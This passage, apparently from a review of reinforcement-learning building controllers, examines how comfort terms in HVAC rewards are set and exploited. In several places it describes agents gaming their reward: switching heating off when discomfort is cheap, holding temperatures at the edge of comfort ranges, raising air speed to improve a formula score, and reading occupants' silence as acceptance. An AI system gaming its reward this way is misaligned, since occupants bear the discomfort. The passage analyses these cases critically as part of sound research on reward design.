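Liebeskind and colleagues tested the weight's effect by varying it while keeping the building and the weather the same. They used the simulated Brussels house described earlier, which has a 15 kW heat pump and no cooling. They trained two standard RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. At each weight, they tuned each algorithm's training settings separately, then trained it five times. The MPC used the same twelve weights, planned 24 hours ahead and received perfect forecasts. They averaged the results over three test fortnights outside summer.

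The reward counts energy use of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day as one unit. Over a whole test, the total penalty is therefore

$$S = 48E + wC,$$

where $E$ is energy in kWh per square metre, $C$ is the violation in kelvin-hours, and lower scores are better. The house has 192 m² of floor, so one point is worth 4 kWh and one kelvin-hour is worth $4w$ kWh. At an assumed electricity price of €0.30 per kWh, a weight of 0.02 values a kelvin-hour at about 2 cents, and a weight of 2 values it at €2.40.

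If the heat pump stays off for the fortnight, the house uses no heating energy and accumulates 2,390 kelvin-hours, which means that it averages about seven degrees outside its limits, day and night. The SAC agents trained at a weight of 2 kept it well heated, using 2.11 kWh per square metre with 13 kelvin-hours of violation. The two policies score as follows at two low weights:

| Policy | Score at $w=0.02$ | Score at $w=0.1$ |
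|---|---|---|
| Heating off | 48 | 239 |
| Well heated | 102 | 103 |

At a discomfort weight of 0.02, leaving the family in the cold scores about twice as well as heating the house. At 0.1, heating the house scores better. The two policies tie at a weight of about 0.043, where a kelvin-hour of discomfort counts as much as 0.17 kWh of energy, or 5 cents.

The controllers did leave the heat pump off at the lowest weights. The MPC still did so at 0.07. At that weight, the same calculation gives 168 points for no heating and 102 for the well-heated policy, so switching off was no longer the best policy and the MPC was planning badly. Liebeskind and colleagues point to its 24-hour horizon. Warming a cold house with a heavy floor takes a lot of energy on the first day, and much of the benefit comes later. Heat still stored in the building after 24 hours has no value in the MPC's plan. The RL agents,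 which had no such cut-off, started heating at lower weights.

### Gaming, or obedience to a bad price?

The agent arguably obeyed its objective, because the comfort score worked. It recorded every kelvin-hour and got worse as the house got colder. A designer who sets a weight of 0.02 is saying that an hour at one degree too cold matters less than 3 cents' worth of electricity, so a competent agent should switch the heating off.

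The argument for calling this gaming is based on the whole reward instead of the comfort term. Switching the heating off saves about 405 kWh a fortnight, or roughly €120, compared with the well-heated policy, but most families would rather pay for the heat. At 0.02, the reward ranks switching off above heating the home well, which is the opposite of what those families prefer. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy hackable. Pan and colleagues also list misweighting as a kind of faulty reward.

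The penalty is also linear, so the tenth degree below the limit adds as much as the first. Suppose a family agrees that 5 cents per kelvin-hour is fair, with a slightly cool evening in mind. At that rate, eight hours at ten degrees below the limit cost €4, and few people would accept such a night for that amount. A price that is right for small violations can therefore be far too low for large ones, in which case the shape of the comfort score is wrong as well as the weight.

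One way to tell gaming from a badly set weight is to check whether a higher weight would fix the behaviour. In the Brussels house it does, since at 0.1 switching off the heating scores more than twice as badly as running it. A higher weight would not help the person beside the cold window whose thermometer reads 21 °C, because the penalty there is zero at any weight. By this test, switching off the heating is a response to a weight that is too low. Agents have done it in simulation, but it doesn't count as gaming because the comfort score fell along with comfort. It is also much easier to catch than most exploits of temperature bands, because anyone reading the temperature log would find the 2,390 kelvin-hours and the family would complain on the first morning.

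### The range where the weight matters

Most of the change in the Brussels house happened between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. In that range, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. From 0.375 to 2, the RL agents cut violations by a factor of about seven and used 5 to 9% more energy, and the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour rose to as much as 6.5 kWh. Most papers report a single weight and no range, but Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that a single weight is informative only if the reader knows where it lies relative to the range in which most of the change happens.

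Even then, the weight does not fully determine the result. Below about 0.16, the three controllers could differ widely in energy and comfort at the same weight, although each could reach nearly the same trade-offs at some other weight. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* shows a wide gap between two algorithms trained with the same form of reward. SAC cut energy use by 27.6%, but the median zone accumulated 4,513 kelvin-hours of violation in a year. Proximal policy optimisation saved 2.4%, with a median of 615. If both agents had the same weight, they could both be optimal only if they scored equally, so at least one had probably learned a mediocre policy. An owner who chooses a sensible weight may still get an agent that balances energy and comfort as if the weight were different.

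### Replacing the price with a constraint

If the weight is so hard to choose, a designer can try to do without it. The formulation with a weight is called soft, because the controller may break the comfort limits if it pays the penalty. A hard formulation tells the controller to use as little energy as possible while never breaking the limits. Liebeskind and colleagues compared the two:

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
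|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft, $w=2$ | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft, $w=2$ | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft, $w=2$ | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The hard version used about 7% more energy than the soft version under MPC, 33% more under SAC and 30% more under DDPG. None of the hard controllers eliminated violations. A test can begin with the house already outside its limits, and without cooling, a controller can only wait for an overheated house to lose heat.

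The MPC handles constraints it cannot meet by adding a very large penalty for violating them, here with a weight of 1,000. Above a certain threshold, such a penalty keeps the planner within the limits whenever its model allows, and as close to them as possible otherwise. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%, so the MPC's result hardly depends on the exact weight.

The RL agents use a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which is a comfort weight that the training process adjusts. Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent improves its policy, with each unit of violation costing $\lambda$. Then a second network estimates $\hat J_c$, the total violation that the policy will still cause, with later violations counting for less. The algorithm compares this estimate with an allowance $d$ and updates the multiplier:

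$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d),\; 0,\; 100\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and the clip keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 100. The penalty on discomfort, $\lambda$, rises when violations exceed the allowance and falls when they are below it. Ideally, $\lambda$ settles at the lowest value that keeps violations within the allowance, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

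Liebeskind and colleagues set the allowance to zero because they wanted no violations. But the house can start outside its limits, so every policy causes some violation. A violation can't be negative, so the multiplier could never fall, and it reached 100 in all ten runs. At that value, a kelvin-hour of violation counts as much as 400 kWh, almost exactly what the soft SAC agents used to heat the house for the whole fortnight.

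This explains most of the extra energy. When Liebeskind and colleagues trained ordinary soft agents at a weight of 100, soft DDPG used about as much energy as hard DDPG, and soft SAC used more than hard SAC. The 30% is therefore largely the result of a ceiling the designers picked, and the MPC's 7% is a better estimate of how much extra energy strict limits require in this house. The hard RL agents kept the house much closer to its limits than the conventional controller did, but they used 11 to 13% more energy.

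With a constraint, the designer sets the limits and doesn't have to decide what each degree outside the band is worth. This rules out leaving the heating off, as long as heating can reduce the violations. But the constraint relies on the same thermometer and band as the penalty, so any exploit that keeps the penalty at zero also satisfies the constraint.

### Kelvin-hour budgets

A positive allowance would let the multiplier settle. Occupants may also find it easier to say how much discomfort they will tolerate than what a kelvin-hour is worth in electricity. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) built an MPC in which the user sets a budget $\alpha$, the average violation allowed per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.02 kelvin-hours per step comes to about 1.9 kelvin-hours a day.

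The controller keeps a running account of the violation $v$ at each step:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + K(\alpha - v_t).$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the balance and $K$ is a fixed gain. If the house has used less than its budget, the balance grows and the controller widens the temperature limits, by up to one degree in the simulations. If the house has exceeded it, the controller goes back to limits slightly tighter than the official ones. The planner still uses a soft penalty, but the user does not have to tune it.

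The method keeps average violations close to the set budget. In the Brussels house, during the two weeks around the year's peak heating load, budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496. With ordinary soft MPC, the violation changed unevenly with the weight and varied more between runs.

A controller that hits the target also uses nearly all the discomfort its budget allows. With a budget of 0.005, it used 31.9% less energy than the built-in controller and cut violations by 36.2%. With a budget ten times larger, the energy saving rose only to 35.7%. Across the whole house, the larger budget saved about 25 kWh more over the fortnight but added about 60 kelvin-hours of discomfort, so each extra kelvin-hour saved about 0.4 kWh. The choice of budget still implies an exchange rate between energy and discomfort, but the user who makes that choice never sees it. Showing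 users what each budget would save might persuade many of them to choose the smallest.

A running average also lets the controller shift discomfort from one time to another. On weekdays the simulated family is out from 7 am to 8 pm, and the lower limit drops from 21 to 16 °C. Violations in those hours are normally zero, but the budget keeps accumulating. If the controller uses a day's allowance of 1.9 kelvin-hours in the eleven hours when the family is home, the house averages 0.17 degrees outside its limits during that time, about twice the 0.08 degrees that the budget implies. This exploit, shown here by calculation, is small, and counting only occupied time steps would remove it.

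Mild weather can leave more of the budget unused. Shi and Jones ran the controller in an occupied Swiss house for three periods of six days. The runs with budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 ended at 0.0145 and 0.0278, but the run with a budget of 0.050 ended at only 0.0284 because the house needed almost no heating in the last three days. That left about 12 kelvin-hours unused. If a cold spell had followed, the controller could have kept the house half a degree below its lower limit for more than a day without exceeding the budget.

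In that trial, the residents' feedback shaped the formula that combined air and floor temperature, and it led Shi and Jones to lower the limit from 21.5 to as little as 19.5 °C when the sun was strong. The trial shows that a controller can keep to a kelvin-hour budget in a real home. However, the paper reports no comfort ratings from the residents under the three budgets, so it is unclear whether they noticed the difference between 0.015 and 0.030.

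## Predicted mean vote

Predicted mean vote (PMV) uses all six factors that ASHRAE lists: air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. A temperature band covers at most two of them. The Danish engineer P. Ole Fanger published the PMV formula in 1970, and the international standard ISO 7730 adopted it. It estimates the average vote that a large group would give on a seven-point scale, from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) reports that Fanger based the formula on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mainly college-aged students.

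### The body's heat balance

People tend to be comfortable when their body temperature stays within a narrow range, their skin is fairly dry and their body isn't working hard to regulate itself, as ASHRAE's *Chapter 9. Thermal Comfort* explains. Fanger turned this into a calculation. He took the skin temperature and sweat rate of a comfortable person at a given level of activity, and worked out how much heat that person would gain or lose in a given room. The surplus is $L$, in watts per square metre of body surface:

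$$\begin{aligned}L ={}& (M-W) - 0.00305\,[5733-6.99(M-W)-p_a] - 0.42\,[(M-W)-58.15]\\ &- 0.000017\,M(5867-p_a) - 0.0014\,M(34-t_a)\\ &- 3.96\times10^{-8} f_{cl}\,[(t_{cl}+273)^4-(t_r+273)^4] - f_{cl}h_c(t_{cl}-t_a)\end{aligned}$$

$M$ is the heat the body produces and $W$ is mechanical work, which is close to zero in an office. The terms after them are losses. In order, they cover moisture passing through the skin, sweat, moisture in the breath, warming of the breath, radiation and convection. $t_a$ is the air temperature, $t_r$ the mean radiant temperature and $p_a$ the vapour pressure in pascals. Clothing enters through its surface temperature $t_{cl}$ and a factor $f_{cl}$ for the extra surface it adds. Air speed enters through $h_c$, which grows as air moves faster. PMV is then the surplus times a sensitivity that depends on activity:

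$$\text{PMV} = (0.303\,e^{-0.036M}+0.028)\,L .$$

A person at a desk in light summer clothes, in nearly still air at 24.7 °C and 50% humidity, produces about 70 W of heat per square metre of body surface. About 48 W is lost by radiation and convection, 11 W by moisture diffusing through the skin, 5 W by sweating and 6 W by breathing. The losses equal the heat produced, so PMV is zero. At this level of activity, a heat surplus of 19 W per square metre raises PMV by one point.

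### Holding the edge again

Fanger also estimated how many people would be dissatisfied at each average vote, counting anyone who voted +2 or higher, or −2 or lower. The result is the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4-0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}.$$

At a PMV of zero the formula gives 5%, because no single temperature suits everybody. ISO 7730 sorts buildings into three categories by how far PMV may stray:

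| Category | Accepted PMV | PPD at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 to +0.2 | 6% |
| B | −0.5 to +0.5 | 10% |
| C | −0.7 to +0.7 | 15% |

*PIRS* gives ±0.5 as the limit for category A, but that is the limit for category B.

If a reward has no penalty inside the accepted range, the agent has the same incentive to stay at the edge as it has with a temperature band. At a PMV of ±0.5, the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) is twice what it is at zero, but the penalty is the same. Gao, Li and Wen (2019), in *Energy-Efficient Thermal Comfort Control in Smart Buildings via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with such a reward to cool a simulated laboratory in Singapore with 30 occupants. They tried several thresholds, and each time the comfort values clustered closely around the threshold. Wider thresholds also reduced the cooling load. Gao and colleagues correctly present this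 as precise control, but it is also edge-holding in simulation. The only sign of harm is PPD, which is calculated from PMV and so isn't an independent measure. Their comfort score also came from a neural network trained on real votes rather than from Fanger's formula. The network's typical error on a single vote was about 1.1 points, about twice the 0.5 threshold they used when comparing algorithms.

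Designers can remove the free range by putting PPD itself in the reward. But PPD is nearly flat around a PMV of zero, so an agent can shift PMV slightly in the direction that saves energy with almost no penalty. In *Reinforcement learning for energy conservation and comfort in buildings*, Dalamagkidis, Kolokotsa and colleagues (2007) built an early controller that could use PPD, simulated complaints or another comfort measure as its penalty. Their trained agent averaged a PMV of −0.31 over three simulated winter days and +0.73 over three simulated summer days. The summer average corresponds to a PPD of 16%. They remark that energy use depends only on how far the comfort penalty lets the controller go without running the heat pump.

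The agent in *Energy optimization associated with thermal comfort and indoor air control* stayed closer to neutral, keeping predicted mean vote between about −0.1 and +0.07 throughout its operating hours, and still used 4 to 5% less energy than the existing controls. An agent can save energy without approaching the edge of the comfort range if it gives comfort enough weight and the controls it replaces are wasteful.

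### Filling in the six inputs

A building usually has a thermometer, sometimes a humidity sensor, and rarely anything else that PMV needs, so designers assume values for the other inputs. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that nearly all RL comfort studies rely on models of whole populations, simulated votes or building-level data.

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) models occupants in more detail than most studies. It simulates a real seven-zone office in Hebei, China, that has ceiling cameras, and the simulator tracks how many people in each zone are sitting, standing or walking. The reward uses a different metabolic rate for each activity and averages the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) over the people present. But it fixes humidity at 40%, air speed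 at 0.15 m/s and clothing at 0.63 clo (1 clo is roughly a winter business suit), and sets radiant temperature equal to air temperature. The agent's PPD averaged 7.1%, against 9.9% for the best of nine alternatives.

The fixed air speed is an odd choice because the agent controls only fans, one per zone, with settings of off, low, medium and high. Suppose the air temperature gives a PMV of zero at the assumed 0.15 m/s, but the fan moves air past the desks at 0.3 m/s. Fanger's equation then gives a PMV of about −0.24 for someone at a desk. The error is small, and the agent can't raise its comfort score by creating a breeze. But this also means it can't learn that a fan can replace some of the cooling.

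The PMV formula includes radiation, but if there is no radiant sensor and the designer sets radiant temperature equal to air temperature, PMV misses the effect of a cold window almost as completely as a temperature band does. For a person in winter clothes, with air at 21 °C and surroundings at 15 °C, PMV is −0.70 and PPD is 15%. If the designer assumes that the surroundings are also at 21 °C, PMV is −0.12 and PPD is 5%.

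Clothing matters more, and it is one of the hardest inputs to estimate in field studies, as Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021), in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation*, point out. Solving the equation for desk work (1.2 met, the unit of activity), an air speed of 0.1 m/s, 50% humidity and equal air and radiant temperatures gives these limits:

| Assumed clothing | PMV −0.5 | PMV 0 | PMV +0.5 |
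|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 clo (light summer clothes) | 23.0 °C | 24.7 °C | 26.4 °C |
| 1.0 clo (winter indoor clothes) | 19.2 °C | 21.6 °C | 23.8 °C |

A 0.5 clo change in clothing insulation shifts the neutral temperature by about 3 °C, half the width of a 20 to 26 °C band. *PIRS* assumes 0.5 clo from June to September and 1.0 clo in other months, so its ideal temperature drops by that amount at the end of September, much like the seasonal band for the simulated office.

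The clothing assumption also matters when an agent holds the temperature at the edge of the accepted range. An agent that assumes clothing of 1.0 clo can hold a heated office at 19.2 °C and stay within that range. Taking off a jumper removes roughly 0.3 clo. For a worker who has done so, the equation gives a PMV of −1.1 and a PPD of 31%, while the agent's score remains at −0.5 and 10%. The evidence for this exploit is a calculation. The agent doesn't need data on what people wear, because it only has to save energy under a clothing value that is too high.

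A more basic problem with *PIRS* is that its reward calculates PMV from outdoor temperature, because its simulator doesn't expose indoor air temperature. *PIRS* acknowledges that this distorts the penalty in the hottest and coldest months. But the agent can't change the weather, so the comfort term adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't game the term, and the term can't affect which policy is best or protect occupants' comfort. Any advantage over the paper's energy-only agent must come from the term for the electricity grid or from chance variation in training. ISO 7730 also restricts PMV to air temperatures between 10 and 30 °C, and in many climates outdoor air is outside that range for much of the year.

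### The agent that turned up the air

Because PMV depends on air speed, an agent that controls air speed has another way to improve its score. Yao, Huang and Teo (2025), in *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning*, gave their agent control of the temperature and flow rate of the supply air. They calculated air velocity from the flow rate with their own equation and used it in the PMV model. In simulation, the agent learned to raise the velocity, which let it reach the same PMV with less cooling. Yao and colleagues call this "superior intelligence". On average, the agent saved 6.16% more in energy costs than RL agents that controlled only the supply temperature, with 15.15% better thermal comfort.

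The physics is sound, since moving air carries heat away from the body. For people in light clothing doing desk work, raising the air speed from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s raises the neutral temperature from 24.7 to 26.0 °C. On this reading, the agent found a real saving that controllers cannot achieve by adjusting temperature alone.

But PMV describes the heat balance of the whole body. It doesn't register a jet of air on the back of the neck. ISO 7730 treats that as a separate problem and gives a formula for the percentage of people whom a draught will bother:

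$$DR = (34-t_a)(v-0.05)^{0.62}(0.37\,v\,Tu+3.14).$$

$v$ is the air speed near the person and $Tu$ is the turbulence of the flow in per cent, which the standard suggests setting to 40 if it hasn't been measured. At 24.7 °C and 0.1 m/s, the formula predicts that 7% of people will be annoyed. At 26.0 °C and 0.3 m/s it predicts 26%, which is more than the 20% allowed in category B. PMV, which comes from another formula in the same standard, is zero in both cases and so doesn't show this difference.

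The draught formula may be too pessimistic here. It comes from experiments in which people felt neutral or cool, and in warm rooms many people like a breeze. Energy Manager, a trade publication, reports that the 2010 edition of ASHRAE Standard 55 added a method to account for the cooling effect of air faster than 0.15 m/s and, drawing on field studies, let moving air offset much of the need for cooling. Where occupants can't adjust the air speed themselves, later editions limit it to about 0.2 m/s below 23 °C and allow up to 0.8 m/s above 25.5 °C. An air speed of 0.3 m/s is therefore well within the limit at 26.0 °C but would exceed it at 22 °C, although PMV would reflect only a small change in heat balance.

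PMV also depends on the speed of the air around the body. Yao and colleagues describe evaluating PMV from the temperature, flow rate and velocity of the supply air, which moves much faster at the vent than at a desk. If the velocity in the formula is higher than the velocity at the desk, the agent gets credit for air movement that occupants don't feel, and they are left in a warmer room. This would be a simple form of gaming, but it is a conjecture.

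The reported 15.15% can't show whether the agent is skilled or has found a gap in PMV, because it measures comfort with the formula that the agent was trained on. To test this in a real office, engineers would tune a temperature-only agent and an air-speed agent to the same PMV, then alternate them on randomly chosen days through a warm month. They would measure air speed beside seated people at ankle, waist and head height. Each afternoon they would ask people whether the conditions were acceptable and whether they wanted more air movement, less, or no change. If acceptability held up on the air-speed days, the agent's behaviour would be skill. If it fell and people asked for less air movement, the agent would have found a gap in PMV. A desk-level air speed well below the value in the reward would point to the vent problem instead.

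Nobody has run such a trial yet. The substitution has been observed in simulation, but the harm has only been calculated, and the calculation probably overstates it in summer. In warm weather, using the substitution looks more like skillful control than gaming.

### How well PMV predicts real votes

The formula predicts people's votes poorly, although it has so far served as the standard for judging the agents. Cheung and colleagues tested it on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which pools more than 50 field studies from around the world. In 56,771 cases, the database held both a person's vote and a PMV for the conditions at the time. They sorted the votes and PMVs into the seven points of the scale and counted matches.

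PMV matched occupants' votes 34% of the time. On average it missed by about one point, and it explained only 8% of the variation in votes. When it predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time, worse than picking a point on the seven-point scale at random. Accuracy was similar in air-conditioned and naturally ventilated buildings, at 35% and 34%, but fell to 25% in homes, where much of the RL research on heating is done.

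A simple rule using only air temperature, with cut-offs set by judgement, matched 35% of the votes. A similar rule with cut-offs fitted by machine learning matched 43%, partly because it classed everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral. These comparisons slightly overstate how good the simple models are, because a model can raise its match rate by defaulting to "neutral". About 41% of the votes were "neutral", so a formula that always predicted "neutral" would also beat PMV, but it would be useless to a controller.

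The group averages are fairer to PMV, which Fanger designed for groups. For people in conditions with about the same PMV, Cheung and colleagues found

$$\text{mean vote} = 0.41 \times \text{PMV} + 0.16 .$$

Real groups responded less than half as strongly as predicted. Across the category B range, from −0.5 to +0.5, the fitted average vote rises only from −0.05 to +0.37. This weakens the case against edge-holding. PPD predicts that an agent moving from 0 to +0.5 doubles the number of dissatisfied people, but the average person in the database would hardly notice the change.

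When PMV predicted "neutral", about a quarter of the votes on acceptability were negative, compared with the 5% that PPD predicts. PPD was much more accurate when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from people's actual sensation votes. For votes between −1 and +1, it was close to the observed share who found conditions unacceptable. The error therefore comes mainly from predicting sensation, not from estimating dissatisfaction based on it. ASHRAE nevertheless removed PPD from Standard 55 in 2017 because of its low accuracy.

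PMV's defenders can blame inaccurate inputs, since the studies in the database used different instruments and estimated clothing and activity in different ways. Such errors flatten the relation between prediction and vote even if the formula is perfect. Cheung and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the formula or its inputs are at fault, but reply that a formula is of limited use if trained researchers can't supply its inputs accurately. This argument is stronger for RL, where the designer often sets one clothing value for a whole season.

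*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* (Du, Lian and colleagues, 2022) found similar results in a different dataset, 41,977 records from the Chinese Thermal Comfort Database. PMV matched occupants' votes in 41.2% of cases in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling. Three revised versions that allow for people's adaptation to their climate did better, but by no more than 5%.

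*Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (Arens, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010) used three databases of occupant satisfaction to compare the narrow class A range with the wider B and C ranges. Class A brought no gain in satisfaction, and the difference between B and C was small. This is the result to expect if PMV is a weak predictor of satisfaction near neutral. Narrow ranges also take more energy to maintain.

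This matters for agents that hold the centre of the range as well as those at the edge. An agent that moves a room from a PMV of 0.4 to 0.1 improves its score, but quite possibly nobody in the room is any more satisfied. That would be gaming, but harmless unless it used extra energy. This is conjecture for any particular agent, because Arens and colleagues compared temperature ranges, not controllers. Still, a survey might well not show an improvement like the gap between 9.9% and 7.1% PPD in the Hebei simulation.

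### Changing the standard instead of the room

People respond to discomfort by opening windows and changing clothes, and they get used to the season. Brager and de Dear, two researchers who argued for a more flexible standard, describe the long-standing complaint that Standard 55 took a "one-size-fits-all" approach, allowing for the time of year only through clothing and activity. Its laboratory tests were meant only to find the best settings for fully climate-controlled buildings. About 22,000 sets of field observations from around the world then showed that the indoor temperatures people find comfortable rise with the outdoor temperature, especially in naturally ventilated buildings.

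The adaptive comfort model turns this into a line. In ASHRAE's version,

$$T_{comfort} = 0.31\,T_{out} + 17.8,$$

where $T_{out}$ is the average outdoor temperature over roughly the past one to four weeks. The standard expects 80% of people to accept temperatures within 3.5 °C of the line. A European version uses $0.33\,T_{out}+18.8$, with a typical margin of 3 °C. Neither formula needs clothing, activity, humidity or air speed, so an RL designer can compute the target from a weather record.

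In hot weather, the adaptive model allows much higher indoor temperatures than PMV. When the outdoor average is 30 °C, ASHRAE's version gives a comfort temperature of 27.1 °C and an upper limit of 30.6 °C. The European upper limit is 31.7 °C. The PMV limit for category B, with light clothing and little air movement, is 26.4 °C. A designer can therefore raise the limit by 4 °C or more by replacing PMV with the adaptive model in the reward. An agent could then leave the cooling off for much of the summer and report no violations.

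ASHRAE doesn't allow this substitution in an ordinary air-conditioned office. The adaptive model applies to spaces where occupants control the windows and no mechanical cooling is running, and where they are free to change their clothes. The restriction has a reason behind it. Under similar clothing, activity, humidity and air movement, people across very different climates choose similar temperatures, according to ASHRAE's handbook chapter. Much of the tolerance in naturally ventilated buildings may therefore come from what people there can do about the heat. Sealed windows and a dress code would take that away, while the formula would go on granting the extra degrees. (Whether people who have grown used to heat are as well off as people who never had to is a separate, ethical question.)

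In a building that can run with or without mechanical cooling, the restriction on adaptive limits creates an exploit. Suppose the reward uses PMV limits while the cooling is on and adaptive limits while it is off. With an outdoor average of 30 °C, a room at 29 °C is 2.6 °C too warm while the chiller runs. If the agent switches the chiller off, the same temperature immediately counts as comfortable, without using any cooling energy. This calculation applies to any reward written that way. None of the rewards described so far switches limits like this, but a designer who followed the standard literally could end up with one that does.

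A summer test by Dalamagkidis and colleagues suggests that results depend on the comfort measure used. They had expected similar results with any measure, and listed the adaptive standard as an alternative to PPD in their reward. The agent kept the room at an average of 26.5 °C, with a PMV of +0.73, just outside even category C. The adaptive model would have put the ideal temperature at 26.5 °C if the preceding weeks had averaged 28 °C outdoors.

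## Complaints, votes and thermostat overrides

Temperature bands and PMV predict comfort from the conditions in a room. A designer can also infer comfort from what occupants do, and penalize the agent whenever someone complains, votes for a different temperature or changes a setting the agent chose. This method requires no guesses about clothing or air speed, and it allows for people who like different temperatures. But there is no penalty when nobody acts, so an uncomfortable occupant who does nothing has the same effect on the reward as a comfortable one.

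### One cent per override

An early example controlled lights. In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer turned his own home in Colorado into the Adaptive House. He trained its lighting controller by Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the long-run cost of each action in each situation. The reward charged the controller $0.072 per kWh of electricity and $0.01 for each device whose setting the inhabitant overrode. The controller also tested the inhabitant by trying dimmer settings, and adopted them if no complaint came. (Mozer later remarked that the house had trained him as well.)

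At those prices, one override is equivalent to 0.14 kWh, which is what a 60 W lamp uses in 2 hours and 19 minutes. The controller should use no more energy than that to avoid an override.

Suppose people override the thermostat on only a fraction $f$ of the occasions when they are uncomfortable. If each override costs the agent $c$, each uncomfortable occasion costs it $fc$ on average. If $f$ is one in four, Mozer's cost of one cent per override averages a quarter of a cent per uncomfortable occasion. Preventing one such occasion is then worth only 0.035 kWh to the agent, enough to run the same lamp for 35 minutes.

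If $f$ were constant, the designer could correct the badly set weight by estimating $f$ from a survey and raising the charge to four cents. But $f$ can depend on what the agent does. Suppose half of the people who are cold object when the temperature drops suddenly, but only a tenth object when it drifts down over an afternoon. The agent can then cause the same discomfort for a fifth of the charge by lowering the temperature slowly, and raising the charge leaves that ratio unchanged.

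People may also stop objecting. Suppose a dimmer setting saves 0.08 kWh an evening, worth 0.58 cents, and the inhabitant overrides it immediately on five evenings before giving up. The controller has then lost five cents, which it recovers after nine evenings without an override. A controller that keeps testing dimmer settings could discover this by chance, without planning it, and count the lack of overrides as acceptance. The calculation shows that the exploit would work on an inhabitant who gives up that easily.

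Mozer was probably not that inhabitant, since he had built the system and knew how to correct it. The same is probably true of the researchers who, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *LightLearn published in Building & Environment* (2018), tried LightLearn, a later RL lighting controller, in their own offices. People who know that a controller is learning from them have an unusually good reason to object.

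### The Ottawa trial

A trial in an occupied academic building in Ottawa, published in *Energy & Buildings* in March 2026, applied the same idea to heating. One of the paper's authors founded BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that sells HVAC control software. The company's account, *Comfort speaks in more than one way*, describes a multi-armed bandit, a learning method that repeatedly tries a set of options, here temperature settings, and tracks how well each one performs. The system makes a small adjustment and waits. It "wins" if energy use falls and nobody touches the thermostat, and "loses" if somebody overrides the change.

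In one zone, where occupants seemed content with slightly lower winter temperatures, the system saved up to 12.7% of energy. In another, occupants preferred warmer temperatures and the system kept the zone warmer. The second zone is the best evidence in the trial's favour because it shows that at least some people in the building could reach a thermostat, used it, and got the temperature they asked for.

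It is less informative about the quiet zone, where people may have been comfortable or may have put on a jumper. BrainBox AI presents "No surveys" as an advantage, since people tire of surveys and begin to rush or skip them, but its account mentions no separate check on comfort. We therefore don't know whether the 12.7% saving reduced comfort, and quite possibly it didn't. It is only a conjecture that the system gamed its score in the quiet zone. A short questionnaire in both zones, before and after the change, would do much to settle the question.

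The trial followed a simulation study, *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024), in which Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues trained an agent on the unprompted overrides of synthetic occupants. The agent quickly learned the preferences of every occupant type they tried. The energy savings varied with those preferences and with how erratically the occupants used their thermostats.

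Other companies also treat a lack of occupant action as a sign of comfort. Schneider Electric tested an AI room controller at three of its own offices in Montreal and Edmonton and at a fourth site in Ottawa. Very few users switched the AI off, and a company representative told Facilities Dive, a trade publication, that this tended to indicate people were "not noticing an issue". That may be right, but switching off a feature is a bigger step than adjusting a thermostat, so this measure probably misses even more discomfort than a count of overrides.

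### Who overrides, and when

Overrides carry information about comfort. Some of the best evidence comes from demand response, in which a utility cuts back heating or cooling in many homes when the grid is under strain. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 pm and lasted three hours, and the override rate was 12.9%. The rate varied with the outdoor temperature and the length of the event, as would be expected if people overrode because they were hot. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, mention a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which about 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one.

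The other 87.1% were not necessarily comfortable, since many homes are probably empty at three in the afternoon. The override rate also depended on how often a household normally changed its setpoint and on its past experience of such events, so two equally hot homes can produce different signals because one household adjusts its thermostat more often. An agent penalized for each override would incur fewer penalties by letting the home that adjusts less often get hot, which raises a question of fairness between occupants.

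The right penalty for a request also depends on how much effort the request takes. *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings* (Gunay, Shen and colleagues, 2018) analysed requests from four large offices. In three of them, staff changed the setpoint after a hot or cold complaint. In the fourth, occupants could adjust their own thermostats. Complaining takes more effort than pressing a button, so a penalty that suits the fourth building would probably be too low in the other three.

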